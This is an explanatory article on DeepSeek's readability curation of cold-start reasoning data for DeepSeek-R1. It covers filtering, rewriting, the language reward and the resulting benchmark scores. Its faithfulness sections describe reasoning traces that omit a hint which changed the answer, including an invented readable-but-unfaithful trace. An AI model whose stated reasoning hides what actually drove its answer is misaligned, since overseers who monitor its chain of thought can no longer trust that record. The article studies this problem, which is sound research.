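# Readability curation of cold-start reasoning data in open reasoning models

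## What cold-start reasoning data is, and what readable and faithful mean

Cold-start reasoning data is a small set of worked solutions that developers use to fine-tune a language model before they begin reinforcement learning on it. Each example contains a question, a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its final answer, also known as a chain of thought) and the answer. The traces often come from another model, and they can be repetitive or switch language mid-sentence. Several developers of open reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, therefore discard some traces and rewrite or translate others before fine-tuning, a cleanup that can be called readability curation.

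People read reasoning traces to find out how a model reached its answer. Cleaning up a trace makes it easier to read, but doesn't necessarily make it a more accurate record of what the model did, and might make it less accurate.

### The training stages

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. A base model can continue a text, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions in a set way.

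In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model a question and the output they want, then adjust its parameters to make each successive token of that output more probable. The usual objective treats all tokens alike, so the model learns a trace's language, pronouns and layout along with its arithmetic. The wording of the examples therefore affects how the model writes its own reasoning.

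In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), the model writes its own outputs and a program checks the final answers. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, draws a group of outputs for each question, sixteen in the case of its reasoning models, and gives each output *i* a reward *r*. It then scores each output against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

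Here *G* is the size of the group. Training makes outputs with a positive score more probable and outputs with a negative score less probable. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between specified tags. Neither reward depends on whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

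Cold-start data is a small set of SFT examples used to train the base model before RL. It is meant to give RL a better starting point, since RL can only strengthen kinds of output that the model already produces some of the time.

Readability became an issue when DeepSeek skipped that step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by RL directly from the base model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its traces were hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's bilingual training text and the absence of any reward for staying in one language.

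DeepSeek-R1 was the company's remedy. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes four training stages: SFT on cold-start data, some of it from DeepSeek-R1-Zero; RL with an added reward for language; a second, much larger round of SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others; and a final round of RL. The second round of SFT starts again from the base model, not from the checkpoint trained on the cold-start data. The cold-start traces therefore influence the finished DeepSeek-R1 only indirectly, through the traces that the intermediate model wrote.

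### Filtering, rewriting and rewarding

Developers have three ways of getting readable traces, and DeepSeek used all of them on DeepSeek-R1. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the question is: "Pens come in packs of three, and a pack costs two dollars. What do twelve pens cost?" A source model (the model that writes the original traces) produces this:

> Twelve pens, three per pack, 所以 four packs. Two dollars each, 一共 eight. Wait, check: four times two, eight. Good.

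The two Chinese words mean "so" and "altogether". The answer is right.

Filtering keeps or discards whole traces without changing their text. A filter against language mixing discards this trace even though its answer is correct. If the source model has written another trace for the same question entirely in English, the filter keeps that one. Otherwise, the question drops out of the data. Filtering may therefore change the mix of problems and methods.

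Rewriting keeps the example and changes the words. A second model, or a person, might turn the trace into this:

> I need to find the price of twelve pens. Each pack holds three, so I need four packs. At two dollars a pack, that comes to eight dollars. Let me check: four times two is eight.

The question stays in the data, and the reader no longer needs to know Chinese. But the source model never wrote these sentences. The rewriter added a first-person voice and made the abrupt check polite. A heavier rewrite could have removed the check or added a step the source model never took, and a reader of the finished text could not tell.

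Rewarding a property happens later, during RL, and nobody edits anything. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward equals the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The original trace has twenty words, eighteen of them English, so it gets 0.9 on top of its reward for the right answer. An all-English trace gets 1.0. The difference is small next to the full point for accuracy, but the group formula rescales it. If sixteen outputs are all correct and properly formatted, with eight mixed-language and eight in English, the English ones score +1 and the mixed ones −1. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group where half are wrong. On questions the model already gets right every time, language can be the only remaining training signal.

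### Readability depends on the reader

Readability is how easily a given reader can follow a trace. Many papers call it legibility, and they differ on who the reader is.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines readability in terms of the person who asked the question. On its scale of 0 to 4, a trace that is easy to follow and stays in the language of the prompt gets 4, and one that mixes languages gets 2. A trace wholly in another language gets 0, the same as gibberish, even if its reasoning is flawless. The scale does not measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused or mistaken trace can still get 4 if a person can follow it. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the grading, so the scores measure how readable a trace is to an AI judge instructed to stand in for a human.

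Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, judge a trace's legibility by how well a weaker model can use it. They give a small language model longer and longer opening portions of the trace and record how often it can finish the problem correctly. A trace that skips steps may suit an expert but be too hard for the small model to follow.

These choices lead to very different results. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.7 out of 100 for legibility in the tests by Emmons and colleagues, but came eleventh of twelve models on the main measure used by Roytburg and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the question sets differ and the small-model measure penalises missing steps, which Emmons and colleagues score separately as "coverage" (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a user would need to arrive at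 the answer). Still, filtering out mixed-language traces helps one kind of reader but may do little for a smaller model that has to check the work.

### Faithfulness depends on the model

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation its model used to produce the answer. The usual starting point is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language-processing systems in general. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either without the other. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter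 of degree, since any explanation simplifies.

Faithfulness is a relation between a text and the model that wrote it, so the same words can be faithful from one model and unfaithful from another whose answer was already fixed before it wrote them. Filtering does not change how faithful the remaining traces are to the source model. Rewriting produces text that the source model did not write, so the result can at best be an accurate paraphrase of the original trace. A model trained on the curated data writes new traces, and determining how faithful those are requires testing that model.

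Researchers usually look for two things: that the answer depends on the text, and that the text leaves out nothing that decided the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give both a precise form. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer. The trace is "necessary" if changing *C* changes *A*. It is "complete" if, for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer:

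$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

This quantity rises above zero if something in the prompt affects the answer without going through the trace. A further condition, "sufficiency", holds when the trace carries enough information to determine the answer. Sufficiency alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a trace can contain a valid derivation that the model didn't use.

In a hint test, researchers add a suggestion to a multiple-choice question, such as "a Stanford professor favours option B", and keep only the cases where the suggestion changed the model's answer to B. They then count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases mention the suggestion, to measure how often the traces leave out something that decided the answer.

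In a perturbation test, researchers alter the trace, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and have the model answer from the altered version. If the answer rarely changes, the model was probably not relying on the text. If it changes often, the answer depends on what the trace contains.

Perturbation tests for reasoning traces draw heavily on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one of its examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% inside the trace, the model continued from the altered figure to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, which showed that it was using the text. They also reworded traces, in case the phrasing carried hidden information, and replaced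 traces with rows of dots, in case the model only benefited from extra computation before answering. Each test rules out one way of being unfaithful, and the researchers treat none of them as conclusive. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) cautions that an answer that changes with the trace does not prove that the model used only the trace.

A different weakness of hint tests is that someone must decide what counts as acknowledging the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a trace may mention the hint only in a closing check, without the hint having shaped the reasoning. Conversely, *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias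 that builds up over many steps. The trace would then reflect much of the hint's effect without mentioning the hint, and whether that counts as unfaithful depends partly on the definition.

As described, both tests evaluate a whole trace, which gives little information about individual steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from successive points in its own trace and recorded how often it reached its original answer. Two of the steps were self-checks in nearly the same words. One made no difference, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in a point's coordinates, raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Both steps are readable, but reading them does not reveal which one mattered.

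The pens make the same point for whole traces. Suppose a model answers "24 dollars" because it has overlooked the packs. Add a remark that a professor thinks the answer is eight dollars, and it writes:

> Twelve pens make four packs of three. Four packs at two dollars each cost eight dollars.

The English is clear and the answer is correct. But the professor's remark changed the answer and the trace does not mention it, and suppose also that the model still answers "eight" when researchers change "four packs" to "five packs" in the text. This trace is readable and unfaithful. Now suppose that another model, with no hint in its prompt, writes only:

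> 12÷3 → 4包, ×2 → 8

A reader who doesn't know Chinese will have trouble with 包 ("packs"), and the shorthand contains no explanation. Yet if researchers change the 4 to a 5, the model answers "ten", and the trace omits no other influence on the answer, so it is faithful despite being hard to read. A filter that required a correct answer and a single language would keep the clear English trace and discard the shorthand.

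## How DeepSeek-R1's cold-start traces were made

DeepSeek has published two accounts of its cold-start data. The shorter one is in the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that the company collected thousands of long traces and "explored" four ways of getting them: giving a model a long trace to imitate, prompting models directly for detailed answers with reflection and checking, gathering readable outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and having people refine the results. DeepSeek did not say how much each approach contributed or what the refining involved.

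*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives the fuller account in its supplementary information. It gives the sampling temperature, names the filters, prints several of the prompts and explains why DeepSeek wanted first-person traces. The procedure combines filtering with rewriting, but the text doesn't fully specify the order of the steps.

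### Choosing among DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces

DeepSeek began with thousands of reasoning questions, which it describes only as high-quality and diverse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated several traces for each at a temperature of 1.0, which means it sampled each token using exactly the probabilities it had computed. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens more heavily. DeepSeek calls 1.0 relatively high, and in January it reported testing its models at 0.6. The higher setting produces more varied traces for the same question, which gives a filter more to choose from.

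DeepSeek then kept only traces with correct final answers. For mathematics, it compared answers using sympy, a software library for algebra that can recognise 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 as the same expression. This filter selects only loosely for correct reasoning, since a trace with two mistakes that cancel out will pass.

Programming questions took more work because the competition websites don't publish their tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, then wrote programs to generate test inputs. The prompt asked for inputs large and awkward enough to make an inefficient solution run out of time, such as a long string of one repeated letter. DeepSeek used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then chose sets of tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions.

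A second set of format rules detected repetition and language mixing, and DeepSeek discarded traces that broke them, no matter how good the mathematics was. DeepSeek has not published the thresholds, so outsiders don't know whether a single stray Chinese word was enough to disqualify a trace.

The filters also influence which questions remain. Suppose DeepSeek-R1-Zero answers a question correctly with probability *p*, a fraction *q* of its traces pass the format rules, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* traces survives is:

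$$1 - (1 - pq)^k$$

DeepSeek doesn't give its value of *k*. If it were eight traces per question and half of them were readable, a question that the model gets right nine times in ten would stay in the data about 99% of the time, and one that it gets right once in ten about 34% of the time. The data would lean towards questions that the model usually gets right, and more strongly if its traces on hard questions were also less readable.

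### Rewriting the surviving traces

The *Nature* supplement contains two descriptions of the rewriting that don't quite agree. In one, annotators first rewrote DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek put these examples into a prompt, and a language model rewrote further traces in a similar style. People then checked all of the language model's output for "quality and consistency".

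The other description starts with how the questions were collected and does not mention annotators. After the filtering, DeepSeek-V3 (the company's general-purpose chat model, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1) refined both the reasoning and the summary that follows it. To deal with language mixing, DeepSeek instructed V3 to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

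The two descriptions probably refer to the same process, in which DeepSeek sampled and filtered traces, annotators restyled some of those that survived, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest in the same style and translated where necessary, and people checked the output. But DeepSeek does not name the model that imitated the annotators, or say whether the annotators worked on filtered or raw traces. DeepSeek-V3 could also have refined the traces in a separate pass after the human check, in which case perhaps nobody checked the translations.

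It is also unclear why DeepSeek-V3 needed to resolve language mixing if a filter had already removed every mixed-language trace. The filter may have removed only the badly mixed traces. Or DeepSeek-V3 may have mainly translated traces written entirely in the wrong language, such as a Chinese trace for an English question, though that fits less well with DeepSeek's stated purpose.

DeepSeek restyled the traces so that they would start by making sense of the problem, continue with detailed reasoning that includes reflection and verification, and use the first person throughout. It used translation to match each trace's language to the question's. A filter on language mixing cannot guarantee that match, because it would pass a trace written entirely in Chinese even if the question were in English. It is less clear what the human check selected for, because DeepSeek has not published the annotators'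 guidelines.

For questions as simple as "1 + 1 = ?", DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 two worked examples and had it write the whole response, instead of using output from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek wanted these responses to be concise and properly structured. The worked example for 5 + 4 has a three-sentence trace, beginning "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4", followed by a solution in two numbered steps. The traces show how short reasoning should look, since DeepSeek-V3 could presumably add 5 and 4 without them.

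### Why the traces say "I"

In January 2025, DeepSeek gave mainly technical reasons for using cold-start data. It wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of RL, and it listed readability and better performance as the advantages over DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the *Nature* supplement, it calls the motivation "primarily product-driven" and says users tend to find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles first-person thought. DeepSeek reports, without giving counts, that DeepSeek-R1 uses "I" more often, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was more likely to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns.

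The change of pronoun barely affects whether readers can follow the reasoning, since "we square both sides" is as clear as "I square both sides". Keeping a trace in one language does help, because a reader who knows no Chinese can't understand the Chinese parts of a mixed trace. DeepSeek groups both changes under user experience, so its cleanup selected partly for traces people can understand and partly for traces they enjoy reading.

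DeepSeek concedes that the first-person style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". It adds that the vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect heuristics its staff engineered and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. Peer review may have influenced this warning. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team reduced the anthropomorphism in its descriptions in response to reviewers' comments.

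Some of the vividness was not engineered, however. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a trace in which an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no cold-start data, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek also found that reflective words such as "wait" became more frequent as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went on. The habit of stopping to reconsider therefore appeared during RL, and the curators then favoured traces that showed it in a chattier voice. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "Wait, let me check", a user can't tell from the words whether RL strengthened the habit because it led to correct answers or the model is imitating a style that annotators liked.

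DeepSeek also concedes that the rewriting might lose something, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", meaning people's existing ideas of what good reasoning looks like. In January, however, under the heading "Potential", the company had attributed better performance than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's to cold-start data designed "with human priors".

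Both claims could be true, since a human pattern might help a model now and still hold it back later. But the concession conflicts somewhat with DeepSeek's argument for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero without SFT, which was that human-written solutions often omit reflection and verification and that imitating people can keep a model from finding better methods. The cold-start recipe is a compromise that takes its mathematical and programming solutions largely from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and rewrites them in a human voice, which works only if the rewriting preserves the reasoning.

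### Fidelity in the summary and in the trace

DeepSeek explicitly addressed this problem for one part of the output, the worked solutions that follow the traces. DeepSeek-V3 had to write these because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer. The *Nature* supplement reproduces the prompt, which supplies the question and the "thought process" and asks for a clear solution in the question's language. The first requirement is to "Stay faithful and consistent with the given thought process." DeepSeek-V3 must not add reasoning steps or conclusions missing from the original, or try to solve the question itself. The rest of the prompt covers presentation, including mathematical formatting and a ban on colloquial language.

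DeepSeek has published no comparable rule for the trace. It has disclosed only the sentence about translation and a description of the tone and structure it wanted from the refinement. It may have instructed DeepSeek-V3, in an unpublished part of the prompt, not to add, drop or repair steps. The human checkers may also have compared new traces with old ones, but DeepSeek mentions only quality and consistency, and a trace can have both while differing from its original. DeepSeek reports no measurement of how closely the rewritten traces match what DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote.

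Suppose DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried a substitution, abandoned it, and then found the answer by testing values one at a time. A rewriter aiming for clarity might omit the substitution and present the search as a plan from the start. DeepSeek-V3 could then follow its prompt exactly and accurately summarize every step of the new trace, but the trace itself would be an inaccurate record of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

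Even a strict rule for editing the traces would have ensured only that they matched DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wording, which may not have reflected the model's actual reasoning. Checking the edited traces against the originals would still have been useful, because it would have shown whether the cleanup made them less faithful.

### The second cleanup

After the first round of RL, DeepSeek needed far more traces and generated them with the newly trained model. It used rejection sampling, in which a model answers each question several times and only the outputs that pass set tests are kept. The main test was again a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 judged some of the answers that could not be marked by fixed rules, comparing them with a reference. Under the example judging prompt in the *Nature* supplement, an answer is correct only if its reasoning and conclusion both agree with the reference. This is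 in principle stricter than matching final answers, though it could also favour solutions that resemble the reference.

DeepSeek found the model's output at this stage "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", even after the cold start and RL with a language-consistency reward. It therefore filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. DeepSeek doesn't mention rewriting the remaining traces, so their text appears to be the model's own.

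The rule on code blocks seems to have removed code formatting from the traces but not the code itself. About a quarter of the examples in the resulting dataset involve programming. In the sample trace that DeepSeek provides for a programming question, the model drafts every method of a small Python class as plain lines of text. The answer then presents the code in a formatted block.

DeepSeek's figures for the full dataset, including the examples it classes as non-reasoning, are:

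| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General (non-reasoning) | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The four reasoning domains account for about 627,000 examples and about 94% of the tokens in the second round of SFT, while the cold-start set contained thousands of examples. Most of the second-round text therefore came from filtering, and DeepSeek has not disclosed any rewriting of it.

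DeepSeek reused parts of the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 for the general examples, which cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. For some of these tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before answering, but simple messages such as "hello" got no trace.

DeepSeek designed the style of these traces from the outset, asking for short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without markdown (the symbols that produce headings and bold type). Above all, it wanted the thinking to begin by considering who the user is, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they have not stated. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek calls the results "artificial reasoning traces" and reports, without giving figures, that they help the model interpret requests more precisely, for instance by drawing attention to format constraints.

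In DeepSeek's sample, a user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace opens with the need to help the user, settles on an underwater setting and suggests the words "waves", "shadows", "caverns" and "mystery", all of which appear in the poem. A designed trace may therefore still affect the answer, although one sample cannot establish that it did. The remark about helping the user is weaker evidence of how the model composed the poem, because DeepSeek had asked for traces that start that way.

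### How the style reached the finished model

Because the second round of SFT restarted from the base model, and DeepSeek does not list the cold-start traces among its 800,000 examples, the cold-start style could reach DeepSeek-R1 only through text that a later model wrote. The path had five steps:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the cold-start traces, producing DeepSeek-R1-Dev1.
2. RL on that checkpoint, with the language-consistency reward, produced DeepSeek-R1-Dev2.
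3. DeepSeek-R1-Dev2 wrote the reasoning traces for the larger dataset, and DeepSeek filtered them.
4. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on those traces and the general examples, producing DeepSeek-R1-Dev3.
5. A final round of RL turned DeepSeek-R1-Dev3 into DeepSeek-R1.

The cold-start voice had to survive the RL in step 2 to reach DeepSeek-R1. None of the rewards there favoured or opposed using "I" rather than "we". The training objective also contains a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler term, that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. According to the later revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, this penalty had a small weight (0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow a change of style but not prevent one. A writing habit that doesn't affect the reward has a fair chance of persisting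 under these conditions.

The samples from the second dataset suggest that the use of "I" persisted. The mathematics trace begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", and the programming trace begins "Okay, I need to create a Python class". As far as DeepSeek has disclosed, nobody rewrote either one. The mathematics trace still uses the older "we" several times, and its worked solution uses "we" throughout.

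DeepSeek has not reported how often each checkpoint uses "I", or what happens when the second dataset comes from a model not trained on the cold-start traces. The claim that the style was inherited is therefore an inference from the order of training and a few samples, though a reasonable one, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. The traces for general tasks could have passed on the style more directly, since DeepSeek designed them to be conversational and trained DeepSeek-R1-Dev3 on them.

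In the final round of RL, DeepSeek again rewarded language consistency in the traces, and its harmlessness reward covered both the trace and the final summary. It based the helpfulness reward on the summary alone, to interfere less with the underlying reasoning.

DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no RL afterwards. These models were trained directly on the traces that DeepSeek-R1-Dev2 generated, so a tone that annotators chose for a few thousand examples may now appear in models built on other companies' work.

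The cold-start traces had shown the model how to stay in one language, but DeepSeek saw language mixing return during the subsequent RL, which rewarded correct answers. The mixing was especially common when the questions came in several languages. DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward in response.

### What remains unreleased

DeepSeek has not released the cold-start dataset. The *Nature* supplement lists the public materials as model weights, inference code, usage guidelines and a data sample. It omits the annotators' examples and the full refinement prompt. In April 2025, Marjanović and colleagues noted that the dataset's exact composition was unknown. DeepSeek has since explained much of how it made the traces, but not how many deal with mathematics, programming or one-line sums, or what share came from each method.

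DeepSeek reports that creating the SFT datasets took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at its assumed rental price, out of 147,000 hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 together. The figure covers both rounds of data but not the annotators' time.

Outside readers disagree about how much credit the disclosure deserves. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that it set "a very welcome precedent", because risks are hard to evaluate when companies keep their process private. *Behind the Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's community site whose writer also published a critique, objects that the main text describes the training data in a single sentence. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, welcomed the openness but cautioned in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*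 that it is too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models.

Researchers can download DeepSeek-R1-Zero, sample raw traces from it, and apply filters and a translation step like DeepSeek's to see what such a cleanup can do to a trace. To find out what DeepSeek's own cleanup did, they would need both its original and rewritten traces, and DeepSeek has published neither.

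## What the cleanup cost DeepSeek-R1 in accuracy

DeepSeek published test scores for the checkpoint at each stage of training. The first checkpoint, fine-tuned only on the cold-start data, scored far below DeepSeek-R1-Zero in mathematics and science, and later training closed most of the gap. DeepSeek has separately reported the effect on accuracy of only one readability measure, the language-consistency reward, which it tested in a small experiment.

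### Scores at each stage

The table gives results, in per cent, from the September 2025 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*. CNMO 2024 is the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad. GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
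|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Dev1 | SFT on cold-start data | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Dev2 | RL with language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Final RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek-R1-Dev1 scored 25 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on IF-Eval, but 19 points lower on AIME, 30 lower on CNMO and 10 lower on GPQA. The RL that followed added 15 or 16 points on each of the two mathematics tests, AIME and CNMO, and almost nothing on IF-Eval. The last two stages added about 11 points on IF-Eval and 5 or 6 on each mathematics test.

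The finished DeepSeek-R1 scores 1.9 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME, or about half a problem on a thirty-problem test. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which reduces random variation between attempts but can't correct for an unrepresentative set of problems. DeepSeek-R1 remains 9.3 points behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points behind on GPQA. Leaked answers probably don't explain the CNMO gap, because both models share a base model, and DeepSeek gives its knowledge cutoff as July 2024, before the competition.

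DeepSeek's original comparison, published in January 2025, was more favorable to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported scores of 71.0 on AIME and 73.3 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which put DeepSeek-R1 almost nine points ahead on AIME and about two behind on GPQA. The revision lists higher scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and leaves those for DeepSeek-R1 unchanged.

The cold start left the model well behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero in mathematics but put it ahead in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 58.8% of the medium problems and 17.1% of the hard ones. DeepSeek-R1-Dev1, which had the cold start but no RL yet, solved 73.3% and 23.2%, and the finished model solved 83.5% and 34.4%.

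Better formatting probably doesn't explain much of the gain in programming scores, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems and must usually have presented its code in a usable form. DeepSeek collected competition programming problems for the cold-start data, which may have suited the data to the test. Whatever the reason, the gain is evidence against the idea that readable traces are worse training material for every kind of task.

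### Why the drop doesn't measure readability

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Dev1 differ in much more than the readability of their traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL for 10,400 steps and doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200. R1-Dev1 had no RL. DeepSeek trained it on a few thousand examples, going through them two or three times in batches of 128. If there were 5,000 examples, that would be about 80 to 120 updates.

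DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the "limited size" of the cold-start dataset. This is plausible, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's final score is a high standard for so little training. A few thousand examples still produced a large gain on AIME, from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, and gave the next round of RL a much better starting point.

The later SFT round offers some support for DeepSeek's explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Dev3 learned its reasoning from about 600,000 filtered traces by DeepSeek-R1-Dev2, and it scored slightly higher than Dev2 on all four tests in the table. In the published breakdown, its score fell only on medium programming problems, from 81.8% to 81.4%. Filtering for readability therefore caused no visible loss of accuracy when plenty of data remained.

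DeepSeek appears only to have filtered the traces used for DeepSeek-R1-Dev3, but it also rewrote the cold-start traces. DeepSeek-R1-Dev1 was trained on a smaller, rewritten dataset, so either the size or the rewriting could explain some of its weakness. Filtering for correct answers may also have improved DeepSeek-R1-Dev3 enough to hide a small loss of accuracy from the readability rules.

The gaps that remain at the end of training have other possible causes. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU hours to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 41,000 to train DeepSeek-R1. It also trained DeepSeek-R1, but not DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for helpfulness, harmlessness and general tasks such as writing. More RL on mathematics might have closed the CNMO gap without any change to the cold-start data.

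To isolate the effect of the cleanup, DeepSeek would have to fine-tune three copies of the base model on different versions of the same data. The first would train on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's unedited correct traces, the second on correct traces that passed the readability filter, and the third on rewritten versions of those filtered traces. All three would need the same questions and the same number of examples, because filtering can also remove hard questions. Each copy would then go through the same RL.

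DeepSeek has published no comparison of model copies fine-tuned on raw, filtered, and rewritten traces, so its stage results don't show whether or how much the cleanup reduced accuracy. If every copy scored about 59% on AIME after fine-tuning, the size of the dataset would be the likely problem. If the copy trained on raw traces did clearly better, the cleanup would have reduced accuracy, and the gap between the filtered and rewritten copies would indicate how much of the loss came from rewriting. Scores after RL would matter more than scores before it, since an early disadvantage might disappear over thousands of steps.

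### How a small language reward can dominate

The effect of the language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek applies during RL after the cold start, is easier to work out. The reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the target language, and DeepSeek adds it directly to the rewards for accuracy and format.

Take a group of four outputs that all reach the right answer. Two have traces entirely in the target language, and the other two have one word in ten in another language. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all four, the rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9. Their mean is 1.95 and their standard deviation is 0.05 (dividing by the number of outputs, not by one less). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore gives the two kinds of output these scores:

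$$\frac{2.0 - 1.95}{0.05} = +1 \qquad \frac{1.9 - 1.95}{0.05} = -1$$

Researchers call these scores advantages. Only the difference in language affects the update here, and its size hardly matters. If the weaker traces had one foreign word in a hundred instead of one in ten, the rewards would be 2.0 and 1.99, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

Each output has a single advantage that applies to all of it, so training makes the whole mixed-language trace less probable, including the correct mathematics. If all four answers are wrong, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, so training again makes the mixed-language traces less probable and makes the wrong solutions in the target language more probable.

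Language has much less influence when some answers are right and others wrong. Let *p* be the share of correct answers in a group, and suppose that half the traces score 1.0 for language and half score 0.9, regardless of whether the answer is right. The variance of the rewards is then *p*(1 − *p*) from accuracy plus 0.0025 from language. Between two correct outputs, one in a single language and one mixed, the difference in advantage is:

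$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{p(1-p) + 0.0025}}$$

This comes to about 0.2 when half the answers in a group of sixteen are right, about 0.4 when only one is wrong, and 2 when all are right. Groups with no wrong answers become common as a model improves. A model that is right 95% of the time on a question will get all sixteen attempts right in about 44% of groups, and at 99% this rises to about 85%. The language reward may therefore have had more influence late in training, at least on questions that DeepSeek-R1 already answered reliably.

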